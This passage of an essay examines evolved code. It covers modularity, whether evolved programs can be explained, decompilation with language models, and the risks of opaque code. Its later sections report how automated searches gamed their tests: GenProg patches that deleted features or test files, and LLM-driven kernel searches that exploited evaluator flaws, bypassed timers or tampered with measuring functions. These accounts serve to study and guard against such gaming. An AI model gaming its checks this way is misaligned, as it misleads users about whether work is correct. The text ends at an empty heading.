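A module is a part with many connections inside it and few to the rest of the system. Engineers prefer modules because they can understand, test or replace each one separately. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009), simulated evolution of software, hardware or neural networks almost always produces systems without modules. Non-modular designs are far more numerous and usually score better. A search that starts from a modular design soon loses the modules, because there are so many ways to add a connection between two of them that at least one nearly always improves fitness.

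This can happen even when the task has obvious parts. One goal for a logic circuit was

```
(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)
```

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. An engineer would build two XOR modules and join their outputs. With this goal held constant, evolution typically produced a compact circuit of ten nand gates that did not divide up this way. In a related experiment, *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes an evolved circuit of 11 gates, also without modules, and reports that no smaller circuit can do the job. A gate that serves two purposes saves another gate, so rewarding small designs can make them harder to take apart.

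### Goals that change

Kashtan and Alon found in 2005 that modules can evolve if the goal keeps changing but each new goal shares subproblems with the last. In one of their experiments, the goal switched every 20 generations between the one above and a version with OR instead of AND. Both versions need the same two XOR calculations. The evolved circuits typically had 11 gates in three modules, one for each XOR and one to combine the results. When the goal changed, the circuits needed only a few new connections in the last module to adapt.

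The 2009 paper by Kashtan and colleagues shows why with a model small enough to solve by hand. A system receives two numbers and produces two numbers. Its fitness depends mainly on accuracy, with a small cost proportional to the sum of the squares of its connection strengths. The first goal is to turn the inputs 1 and 1 into the outputs 1 and 1. Two possible designs are:

```
modular:   out1 = in1
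           out2 = in2                     sum of squares: 1 + 1 = 2

mixed:     out1 = ½ in1 + ½ in2
           out2 = ½ in1 + ½ in2           sum of squares: 4 × ¼ = 1
```

The modular and mixed designs both give the right answer, but the mixed design has half the penalty, so a search with this goal alone will settle on it. The second goal is to turn 1 and −1 into 1 and −1. Here the mixed design gives 0 and 0, while the modular one is still correct. This goal also has its own low-penalty mixed design, which fails the first goal. Only the modular design satisfies both goals, so switching between them favours it, although neither goal requires it on its own.

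The two goals have to share subproblems. Kashtan and colleagues report that switching between unrelated goals usually disrupts the search without producing modules. When the goals share subproblems, the search reaches a solution in fewer generations than with a constant goal, and the advantage grows as the task gets harder.

### A price on connections

Modules can also evolve under a constant goal if selection favours fewer and shorter connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks that received a pattern of eight pixels and had to decide whether the left and right halves both contained certain shapes. In half of the experiments, selection favoured only correct answers across all 256 patterns. In the other half, a quarter of the time, selection also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths.

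They measured modularity by dividing each network into the most separate groups they could find, then comparing the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected in a random network. After 25,000 generations, the typical score was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

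The connection cost did not reduce accuracy. The typical network evolved with it answered every pattern correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the typical network evolved without it. Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find for each combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed with and without modules, so accuracy alone did not favour either kind, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular.

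Networks that had evolved with the connection cost also adapted faster when the question changed from whether both halves contained a shape to whether either did. They typically needed three generations, while the others needed 65. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also leads to modules made of smaller modules. Without the cost, this structure did not evolve even when the task itself was hierarchical.

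The type of penalty matters, however. In the two-number model, the penalty favoured the mixed design because it was smaller for four weak connections than for two strong ones. A penalty on gates favours circuits that use the same gate for several jobs. Clune and colleagues instead penalised the length of connections, or in another version their number, which discourages links between distant or unrelated parts.

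These experiments used circuits and networks, so they are only indirect evidence about machine code. But they suggest why searches like GOA and GEVO have no particular tendency to create modules. The task stays the same throughout, and the score measures energy or running time. An instruction can use a result from a distant part of the program without penalty, unless moving the data takes extra time. When the search starts from a human-written program, minimisation at least restores the original design wherever the search changed it for no benefit.

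## Whether a short explanation exists

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine, an early parallel computer, and used it to evolve programs that sort numbers. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview recorded in 2016, he recalls that he could see every line of these programs but couldn't explain why they sorted perfectly. He adds that such a program may not be understandable, in the sense that no one could explain it as a story of causes and effects. He compares it to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped each of its few hundred nerve cells but still can't explain how the whole system works.

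Hillis failed to explain the programs, but he is only one reader. The claim that they have no explanation is much stronger, because it covers every reader and every method of analysis.

### The sorters of 1990

Hillis gave an earlier account of the programs in *Close to the Singularity* (1995). He said they began as random sequences of instructions and bred by exchanging subroutines. He described the result as "absolutely perfect" at alphabetising and more efficient than anything he could have written by hand.

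The experiment Hillis published in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (1990) was narrower. He evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps that each compare the values in two given positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The list is the same whatever the data, so the program has no loops or jumps, and it uses only one kind of instruction. He aimed to sort 16 values with as few comparisons as possible, a problem people had worked on since the early 1960s.

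| Network for 16 values | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Evolved with ordinary test cases | 65 |
| Evolved with coevolving test cases | 61 |

Hillis placed 65,536 networks on a grid, where each bred with others nearby. A network's score was the share of test cases that it sorted correctly, and only the better half of the population had offspring. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a reasonable design that no small change could improve. Nearly every network also came to pass most of the tests, so those tests no longer helped to rank them.

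He therefore evolved the tests as well. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 lists. It scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid sorted incorrectly. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it multiplied, and the networks had to change. Each network also needed fewer tests per generation. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons.

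Hillis describes the same contest between sorters and tests in another Web of Stories interview, *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, so his recollections probably refer at least partly to this work. But the paper doesn't support all of them. The evolved network may have been better than anything Hillis could write, but it needed one more comparison than Green's, which is still the shortest known. Hillis also gave every network the 32 comparisons with which most of the best human designs begin, so the search didn't start from nothing. The paper doesn't discuss whether anyone could explain the result. A sorting network has no subroutines, so Hillis may have had other sorters in mind, but in that case the 61-comparison network is not evidence about them.

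### Proof without an explanation

A computer can prove that a sorting network works even if no one can explain how it works. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 different values, but the computer only has to test the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strings of 16 zeros and ones. By the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts all of these strings will sort any list of 16 values.

To see why it holds, suppose a network fails on some list and leaves a 7 ahead of a 4. If we replace every number below 7 with 0 and every other number with 1, then run the network again, each comparison moves the items as before, except where two items are now equal, and swapping equal items makes no difference. The network leaves a 1 ahead of a 0, so any network that fails on some list must also fail on a string of zeros and ones.

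A network for four values shows how the test works. It has five comparisons, and in this run each of them makes a swap:

```
start                      9 4 7 2
compare positions 1, 2     4 9 7 2
compare positions 3, 4     4 9 2 7
compare positions 1, 3     2 9 4 7
compare positions 2, 4     2 7 4 9
compare positions 2, 3     2 4 7 9
```

One successful run proves little, but there are only 16 strings of four zeros and ones. The first four comparisons reduce them to six patterns:

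| After four comparisons | Number of inputs | After the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 0000 |
| 0001 | 4 | 0001 |
| 0011 | 2 | 0011 |
| 0101 | 4 | 0011 |
| 0111 | 4 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1111 |

Every string ends up sorted, so the network is correct for all lists of four values. The table would be just as convincing to someone who didn't know what each comparison was for.

This network also has a short explanation. The first four comparisons work like a knockout tournament, which sends the smallest value to position 1 and the largest to position 4. Only the middle two can still be in the wrong order, and the fifth comparison sorts them.

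The same explanation covers about half of a 16-value network. The 32 comparisons that Hillis supplied form a tournament of four rounds of eight comparisons each. If the positions are numbered from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, the first round compares positions that differ only in the last digit, and the next three rounds do the same for the third, second and first digits. After these rounds, changing any digit of a position's number from 0 to 1 never leads to a position with a smaller value. Only 168 of the 65,536 possible strings of 0s and 1s have this property. If the evolved network kept all 32 comparisons, a full explanation must still show how the other 29 sort those 168 strings.

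Checking all 65,536 strings on a 61-comparison network takes about four million comparisons, which a modern computer can do in a fraction of a second. But the number of strings doubles with each additional value, and the principle applies only to programs built entirely from such comparisons. A program in ordinary machine code could contain an instruction that treats the number 7 specially, which tests on strings of zeros and ones would not reveal.

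### The length of the shortest description

The strong version of Hillis's claim says that no short explanation exists. One way to make this precise is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. It applies to any string of bits x, including a program in machine code:

```
K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops
```

A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because they have no pattern to exploit, so the program that prints them has to contain them all.

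A counting argument shows that some strings have no shorter description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n bits is at most

```
1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1
```

and each program prints at most one string, so at least one string is left over. By the same reasoning, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

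Most strings have no short description, but this doesn't imply that most evolved programs have none, because an evolved program is far from a random choice among all strings. Its ancestors passed tests, and some of its parts may be copies of one another.

There is also no general way to prove that a particular program has a high complexity. Suppose a trustworthy proof system could prove that some string's complexity exceeds a million bits. Someone could then write a program, perhaps only 20,000 bits long, that goes through every possible proof in order, stops at the first one that proves this for any string, and prints that string. This would contradict the proof, which says that no program under a million bits can print the string, so the system can't contain such a proof. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent proof system has such a limit. We can prove that a program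 is compressible by finding a short description of it, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists.

The measure is of little use for deciding whether a very small program has a short explanation. Hillis's network takes only 488 bits if each comparison names two positions with four bits each. The limit on proofs may lie above that size. But K depends on the language in which the printing program is written, and switching languages can change it by as much as the length of a translator between them, which may be much more than 488 bits.

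### A recipe that explains nothing

The next argument does not come from any of the works cited. An evolutionary search gets its random numbers from a formula, which starts from a number called the seed. If the fitness scores are also exactly repeatable, running the search again with the same seed produces the same program. Suppose the search and its tests take 20,000 bits, the seed takes 64, and the evolved program is a million bits long. The search, tests and seed together describe the program completely in about a fiftieth of its length. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, even if its code is tangled.

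Yet the description doesn't explain how the program works. Someone who has the seed can reproduce every instruction but still can't say what a given instruction is for or what would happen without it. A good explanation has to make those answers possible, and it can be longer than the program, as it was for the four bytes of compiled addition at the beginning.

The example doesn't fit every search. GOA and GEVO relied on measurements that vary from run to run, so repeating their searches would also require a record of those measurements. Hillis's network is so short that the search program would probably be longer. But the example still shows that low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee an explanation, so Kolmogorov complexity can't settle whether Hillis was right.

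Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that, for now, people understand a trained network best through the rules by which it learns. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of numerical weights. Engineers can use the learning rules to build variants and apply them to new problems, while the weights are useful mainly for the one task the network already performs.

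That is a good argument if the aim is to make more networks, but it does not help someone who has to repair this one. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog. Here too, a shorter description has not provided an explanation. They report that researchers have compressed image-recognition networks to around 100,000 adjustable numbers, but that the smaller versions are not understandable in any meaningful sense.

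Their paper also gives the best reason to think that some systems have no compact explanation. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a compact way to judge positions in Go. A network that recognises objects has to store many arbitrary facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil. Sorting, by contrast, can be described in one sentence and requires no facts about the world, so the task doesn't force a sorter to be complicated. If a sorter is hard to understand, the difficulty must come from the way its comparisons work together.

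### Principles taken from evolved designs

People have drawn general principles from some evolved designs. Julian Miller and colleagues evolved small arithmetic circuits and argued in *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits* (2000) that people could discover design principles by studying a series of evolved circuits of increasing size. Their example was the ripple-carry principle, which they could infer from evolved one-bit and two-bit adders. A ripple-carry adder adds binary numbers one column at a time and passes each carry to the next column, much as a child does on paper.

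A principle of this kind is more useful than a description of the circuits, because an engineer can use it to build a 64-bit adder, which no search has ever produced. But engineers already knew the ripple-carry principle, which must have made it easier to recognise. Miller and colleagues also evolved three-bit multipliers with about 20 per cent fewer gates than the best conventional design. The lower gate count is an improvement, but it doesn't in itself provide a rule for building larger multipliers.

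An anecdote from Tierra shows how much an explanation can leave out. In the book *Out of Control*, Thomas Ray recalls that he had written his 80-instruction ancestor program as compactly as he could and expected evolution to save perhaps five instructions. After one night he found a program that copied itself with only 22. He worked out its basic algorithm and circulated an explanation. An MIT student who had read the explanation but not the code tried to recreate the program by hand and got down to 31 instructions. The explanation was enough for the student to write a far shorter program than Ray's original, but the student did not get from it the details needed to save the other nine instructions.

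These cases, the lessons from FunSearch's programs, and the partly explained tone circuit are evidence against the general claim that evolved designs have no explanation. But they are not a fair sample, because researchers are more likely to publish a design they managed to explain.

In another interview, Hillis suggests that nature works more like an engineer than people assume, developing modules with limited interactions so that one can improve without affecting another. Wolfram Science argues that natural selection can shape a system systematically only if its components behave in simple and somewhat independent ways. If so, systems with a long evolutionary history should often have parts that people can explain separately. But a sorter's goal never changes, and Kashtan and colleagues found that simulated evolution with an unchanging goal seldom produces modules.

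### Failing to understand a designed chip

Experts who fail to explain a program may have used the wrong methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried methods from brain research on a processor that people already understand, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator could then output the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours to explain.

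One method was to disable a single transistor and see which games still ran, much as neurologists relate an injury to a lost ability. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each belongs to a general-purpose part, such as an adder, that the game happens to use in a way the others don't, but a brain researcher might wrongly conclude that the transistor specialises in Donkey Kong. The knock-outs in Avida carry a similar risk, because they identify instructions that a function needs without showing what the instructions do.

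*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, a 2020 paper on tinnitus research, notes that the methods gave results strikingly similar to those from real brains, but that none showed how the processor works. A lack of data can't have been the reason, and *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) quotes Jonas and Kording's conclusion that such methods may fall short "regardless of the amount of data".

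The 6502 has a functional decomposition, because engineers designed it with registers, an arithmetic unit and circuits that decode instructions. The study didn't find those parts because its methods were inadequate, so its failure isn't evidence that no explanation exists. Similarly, Hillis's failure to explain his sorters is only weak evidence that nobody can. But the study doesn't show that programmers would do as badly with evolved code, because they have debuggers and a manual that documents every instruction, and they know what kinds of parts to look for.

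### Language models as readers of low-level code

Language models might find explanations that people miss, or at least find them faster. Most of the work so far concerns code that people wrote. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) reports that LLM4Decompile, a family of models trained to turn assembly back into source code, outperforms conventional decompilers such as Ghidra. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, describes another system that suggests names for variables and functions, and reports that users considered 75 per cent of the names good.

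Several of these methods depend on traces of the original source. The survey mentions a finding that accuracy drops significantly when names and other debugging information are missing, and code evolved directly from machine instructions never had any. *C-ing Clearly* also describes a shortage of good training examples for models that summarise compiled code. Most collections pair the assembly with comments from its source, while the paper's own method has a language model write more detailed summaries with the help of C code. Neither method can produce a training set for evolved machine code, because it has no source code.

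*ALT4Decompile* (2025) addresses a different obstacle, which is that language models have trouble following the scattered jumps of a compiled loop. The method recognises typical patterns of jumps and rearranges the assembly into nested loops before giving it to the model. A user study supports its practical value for understanding compiled functions. The method should work on programs from GOA wherever the search left the compiler's loops unchanged. It may do worse where the search created a jump that no compiler would produce, such as the one in blackscholes that came from the bytes of an address.

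A language model's explanation of a program is more useful if someone can check it. *CuBridge* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate expert-written GPU kernels for attention into a clearer form that can still be run. The model annotates obscure instructions, identifies which groups of threads execute which parts, and rewrites each part with a small set of named operations, such as copying a block of data or waiting for a result. The system then runs the rewritten version and compares its output with the original's. If the outputs differ by more than a small tolerance, the model tries again.

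The clearer form also helps with changes to a kernel. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5 to edit one directly, it put a new step before the program waits for a matrix multiplication to finish, so the step used data that might not be ready. CuBridge makes the change in the clear version first, tests it there, and then transfers it to the original code. Predicting the effect of a change is much better evidence of understanding than a fluent summary. But comparing outputs tests only what the kernel calculates, so it wouldn't confirm a comment about why an instruction makes the kernel faster. The kernels also came from experts who had a reason for each step.

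A language model's explanation of evolved code would need the same kind of check, because models can confidently give false explanations, as Oliaro and colleagues found with their kernel-writing agents. For a sorting network, the check takes little computation. Suppose a model claims that, after the first 40 comparisons, the four smallest values are always in the first four positions. The reasoning behind the 0-1 principle lets a computer settle this by running those 40 comparisons on the 1,820 strings that contain exactly four zeros. A few confirmed statements of this kind, each about a different stage of the network, would together form the explanation that Hillis said he couldn't give.

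## What opaque code costs its users

People who use a program that nobody can explain usually have to rely on tests. Held-out tests easily detected the failures of GOA's fast version of fluidanimate, but a fault that no test covers is a greater danger.

### A missing boundary check

Besides the gene-alignment program, GEVO sped up SIMCoV, which simulates a coronavirus infection in the lung. SIMCoV represents a slice of lung tissue as a grid of points and gives each point its own thread. At every step, the program adds up the inflammatory signals from each point's neighbours. Points on the edge have no neighbours on one side, so it first checks whether a neighbour exists.

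GEVO removed this check, which by itself made the program 20 per cent faster. The gain was so large because the program had to make the comparisons for every point, even though only 396 of the 10,000 points in a 100 × 100 grid lie on the edge. Liou and colleagues found that these comparisons accounted for 31 per cent of the instructions in that part of the program.

The search tested each candidate on a 100 × 100 grid for 2,500 steps, and the program without the check passed. On a held-out 2,500 × 2,500 grid, it crashed because it tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access, probably because the faulty reads landed further outside the larger grid. Programs usually store a grid row by row, so when the program looks for a neighbour above a point in the top row, it reads a value one row's length before the start of the grid. That is 100 values back in the small grid, where the memory may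 still belong to the program, but 2,500 values back in the large one.

SIMCoV is also hard to test strictly because it includes random events. Fixing the seed removes most of the randomness, but not all. For example, two immune cells may try to move to the same point, and which one succeeds depends on the order in which the GPU runs their threads. Liou and colleagues therefore accepted any output that was statistically close to the original program's, and a slightly faulty program might pass such a test.

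Once they understood the edit, they could repair it. They put a border of extra points around the grid, each with the value zero:

```
original grid:   rows and columns 1 to n
padded grid:     rows and columns 0 to n + 1
```

Each point reads at most one row and one column away, so with the border of zeros it cannot read outside the stored grid, however large n is. The zeros don't change the sums. The border adds 4n + 4 points, or 10,004 for the large grid, which increases the grid's memory by 0.16 per cent. The padded program was still 14 per cent faster than the original. Someone with only the test results would have had to either discard the edit and lose the whole gain, or keep a program that crashes on large grids.

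### A missing synchronisation call

Another of GEVO's edits is harder to judge. In the hand-tuned gene-alignment program, threads in a group of 32 pass scores to each other through registers. NVIDIA's programming guide recommends first checking which threads in the group are still active. GPUs from the Volta generation onward can split a group and run the pieces at different times, so inside conditional code the guide calls for a version of this check that also makes the threads wait for each other.

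The program's developers used both the older query and the newer one, perhaps to be safe. GEVO deleted the newer one, which made the program 4 per cent faster on the V100, a Volta chip, and made no difference on the older P100. This suggests that the time saved had been spent waiting. The edited program passed every test. But NVIDIA does not publish how Volta schedules its threads, so Liou and colleagues could not determine when the deletion is safe.

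More tests would help less here than they did with SIMCoV. If a program aligned all 4.6 million pairs of sequences in the held-out set without an error, and every alignment had the same independent chance of failing, we could be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below about one in 1.5 million. But a fault of this kind depends on timing, which a new driver or a different workload could change for every alignment at once. Nobody outside NVIDIA can state a condition under which removing the synchronisation call is safe, whereas such a condition is known for the boundary check.

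Evolved code can also fail on a different model of GPU. Some of the code that GEVO evolved from the hand-tuned program on the P100 could not run directly on the V100. After buying a new GPU, a user might have to repeat a week-long search or find the edits that caused the problem by hand. But when GEVO started from the untuned version of the same program, the edits it found on the P100 also worked on the V100, where they achieved 99 per cent of the gain from a separate search.

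### Bug fixes that delete the feature

GenProg uses evolutionary search to repair bugs in C programs. It edits the source code and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large programs, including the interpreter for the web language PHP. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked the 414 patches behind this claim. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output in every test, and correct if it fixed the bug.

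| | Patches | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The other 304 patches failed tests that GenProg had recorded as passed. Most of these errors came from how the tests measured success. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not the image it produced. For php, the script that tested each patch was written in php and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that broke the interpreter could also break the test script.

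Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only deleted functionality or made a function or the program stop early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the patch passed by removing the feature. One such patch for libtiff deleted a faulty check for oversized numbers, reopening a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. Earlier researchers had asked why GenProg could repair bugs with much simpler changes than people made. According to Qi and colleagues, most of the simple changes were wrong, and the bugs needed the more complex changes people made.

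Researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to test how much GenProg's evolutionary search had contributed to its results. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, more than GenProg in both cases.

Qi and colleagues also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the faulty patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced none. They suggest that GenProg's edits can seldom produce a correct repair. The score may also have given the search too little guidance. Most of the bugs made only one test fail, so the original program scored one point less than a perfect repair, and no partial repair could score in between. Friedberg's all-or-nothing test had the same weakness.

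These results may understate the quality of evolved repairs in general. Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the 105 supposed bugs as deliberate changes of function, so fixing them would have meant guessing a new feature. Other evidence on stronger tests is more encouraging. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises a study in which tests that covered more of the code led to better patches. *ARJA* (2017) cites a trial of three repair methods, including GenProg and Kali, on 224 Java bugs. The methods found patches that passed all the tests for 47 bugs, and a manual check confirmed correct repairs for nine.

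*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects some of GenProg's odder solutions. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg passed by making the program return an empty list. In another, a candidate program deleted the files that contained the right answers, and every candidate then got a perfect score. The researchers eventually got working repairs by correcting the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

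None of this required incomprehensible code, because GenProg's patches were edits to ordinary C. A programmer who looked closely could see that most of them deleted something, even when the edits looked more complicated. But Qi and colleagues found no earlier systematic check of whether the patches were correct, although several publications had analysed them. Opaque code makes such a check harder, but readable code is safer only if someone does the check.

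### Speed-ups that came from the evaluator

Searches that use language models can exploit weak tests too. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, into GPU kernels and then evolved faster versions. The company reported that more than 90 per cent of the translations succeeded and that about 75 per cent of the operations ran faster than in PyTorch, and claimed that kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast.

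Outside users could not reproduce the speed-ups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and they turned out to be bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the search had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correctness. A kernel that avoids this check can be extremely fast because it doesn't have to do the calculation.

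The company later published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for such kernels. The average fell to 1.49 when the researchers left out tasks with known flaws. Some of the flawed tasks had results so close to zero that a wrong answer could fall within the permitted error. In others, the result hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could pass without calculating it properly. Flaws like these had made individual kernels seem 50 to 120 times as fast.

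Their replacement benchmark tests each kernel on several kinds of input and measures its speed in more than one way. On these tasks the search achieved still useful speed-ups of up to 2.5 times. Lange and colleagues also had language models read each new kernel and predict whether it would work, to avoid running bad ones. The models were right 82 per cent of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80 per cent about errors in its use of memory, and 73 per cent about whether its results would be accurate. These figures come from small sets with equal numbers of good and bad kernels, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The predictions can save time, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

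### What evaluators do differently in 2026

Newer benchmarks are designed to guard against searches that exploit loopholes. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports kernels that bypassed the timer or exploited the fact that the benchmark repeats the same calculation many times. Its evaluator randomizes the inputs and clears the GPU's cache before every timed run, so a stored answer is useless. It also checks whether a kernel has tampered with the functions that measure it.

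*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrects the PyTorch baseline used for its kernel comparisons and adds hidden tests. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then read each kernel alongside the original program and classify it as legitimate, as one of several kinds of cheat, or as "uncertain" if the code alone isn't enough to decide. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) also uses a language model as a judge, but only after a reachability analysis, which determines without running the program whether a given piece of code can be executed.

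Opacity weakens one of the newer defences, a judge that reads the kernel, because the judge has to understand the code and can be fooled, as happened with KernelSeek. Hidden tests work however obscure the kernel is.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests kernels without anyone having to read them. It installs each one in a complete AI framework, then measures how quickly a language model running on that framework produces text and whether the model's answers are still accurate. The measuring programs run separately, where the kernel can't alter them. If a kernel delays part of its work until the timer has stopped, the text arrives late or the answers are wrong. But the test covers only what the framework does with the kernel. It would miss an error that never changed the model's answers, and that error might matter in another application.

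### Proving that two programs agree

Another option, used by some superoptimisers, is to prove that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input. The best-known one for ordinary processors is STOKE, published in 2013, which makes random changes to short sequences of machine instructions, much like an evolutionary search. It uses tests to reject bad candidates quickly and a proof to confirm the good ones.

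The proof relies on a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The superoptimiser translates both versions into formulas about bits and asks the solver for an input on which their outputs differ. Take these two versions of a comparison:

```
original:    is x greater than y?
candidate:   is x − y greater than 0?
```

The two versions agree on all small numbers, but an 8-bit register can hold only whole numbers from −128 to 127. If x is 100 and y is −100, the difference of 200 wraps round to −56, and the candidate gives the wrong answer. Tests with small numbers would miss this error. A solver would find a pair of inputs that exposes it, and the search could then add that pair to its tests. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the two versions are equivalent, and users can rely on the new one's results without understanding its code.

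Loops make this harder, because a formula has a fixed length and a loop may repeat any number of times. The prover can write out the first ten repetitions, but then the proof covers only inputs that need ten or fewer. To cover every input, it needs a relation between the two programs that holds on every pass. Suppose the original counts i = 0, 1, 2, ... and reads memory at address 4i, while the new version keeps an address p and adds 4 to it each time. The relation p = 4i holds at the start, when both are zero, and if it holds on one pass it holds on the next, because p + 4 = 4(i + 1). Finding the relation is easy here, but may be very hard if a search has rearranged the loop in a way that no programmer would.

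Memory accesses multiply the number of cases a prover has to check. Swapping a write to address p with a read from address q is harmless unless p and q are the same. The addresses may depend on the input, so the prover has to check both possibilities. Code that uses 20 calculated addresses has 190 pairs of addresses that might be the same.

Calculations with fractions raise a different problem, because the processor rounds each result. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Reordering the operations can therefore produce a program that isn't strictly equivalent, even if the user would accept either result. A prover can allow a margin of error, but must then show that the total error never exceeds it.

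None of these limits is absolute. Members of the same group later published superoptimisers for floating-point programs, for rewrites that are correct only under stated conditions, and for loops. But size remains an obstacle. Liou and colleagues note that most work with solvers has dealt with programs of under 200 lines, far shorter than swaptions. They add that a proof about a GPU program would have to express in logical form all the rules for communication between threads. Even such a proof could not justify deleting the synchronisation call, because it could use only the rules that NVIDIA publishes, and those rules require the call.

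### Asking programmers to read the patches

Even a correct program costs its owners more if they can't maintain it. In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012) tested how well people could answer questions about 40 patches for 32 bugs in six large programs. GenProg evolved some of the patches, and people wrote the others, including some that developers later withdrew.

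The 157 participants were 41 students and 116 people recruited online. Each read 23 pieces of C code, all 50 lines long, and answered a question about each piece without running it. The questions came from a list that earlier researchers had compiled by watching programmers at work. For example, participants had to give the value of a variable at a certain line, or the conditions under which the program would reach a line. Fry and colleagues excluded anyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the students' average, which left 102 people and more than 2,100 answers. The students answered only 53.8 per cent of their questions correctly, so even short passages of ordinary code are hard to follow without running them.

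Some participants saw the evolved patches with automatically generated comments. A program compared the code before and after each patch and described the difference in a form such as "When calling A(), if X, do Y instead of Z". The comments described what a patch did but not why. Human patches came with whatever notes their authors had left.

The type of patch made no statistically significant difference to participants' accuracy, but it did affect their speed. They took 20.9 per cent longer to reach a correct answer about human-written patches that had stayed in use than about the original faulty code. They were 10.6 per cent faster with commented evolved patches than with the original code. Without the comments, the evolved patches were slightly less maintainable than the human-written ones.

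In one of the bugs participants dealt with, a PHP function that compares two pieces of text wrongly reported that "abc" and "abcde" were equal, because it stopped at the end of the shorter one. The human patch deleted the three lines responsible. The evolved patch changed a separate function that trims text, and left behind a loop that no longer did anything. Yet participants were 6 per cent more accurate with the commented evolved patch than with the original code, and very slightly less accurate with the human patch.

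The study is weak evidence that evolved code is easy to maintain. The difference in speed was barely statistically significant. Fry and colleagues did not try adding the automatic comments to human patches, so the advantage may come from the comments. Qi and colleagues object that most of GenProg's patches simply delete something, which would make the code quicker to read. They also point out that many of the patches were wrong, and that there is no sign that any participant noticed. People can answer questions about a single line without noticing that the patch doesn't fix the bug.

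People also write faulty patches. Fry and colleagues cite a study of operating systems in which 15 to 24 per cent of the human fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect. In their own study, automatic descriptions of what the evolved patches did seem to have helped, even though nobody knew of a purpose behind the patches. This result may apply more widely, because a program could produce such a description for any edit that changes what the code calculates. It would find nothing to describe in the edits to swaptions, which only moved code to other addresses.

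### Evolved code that people took over

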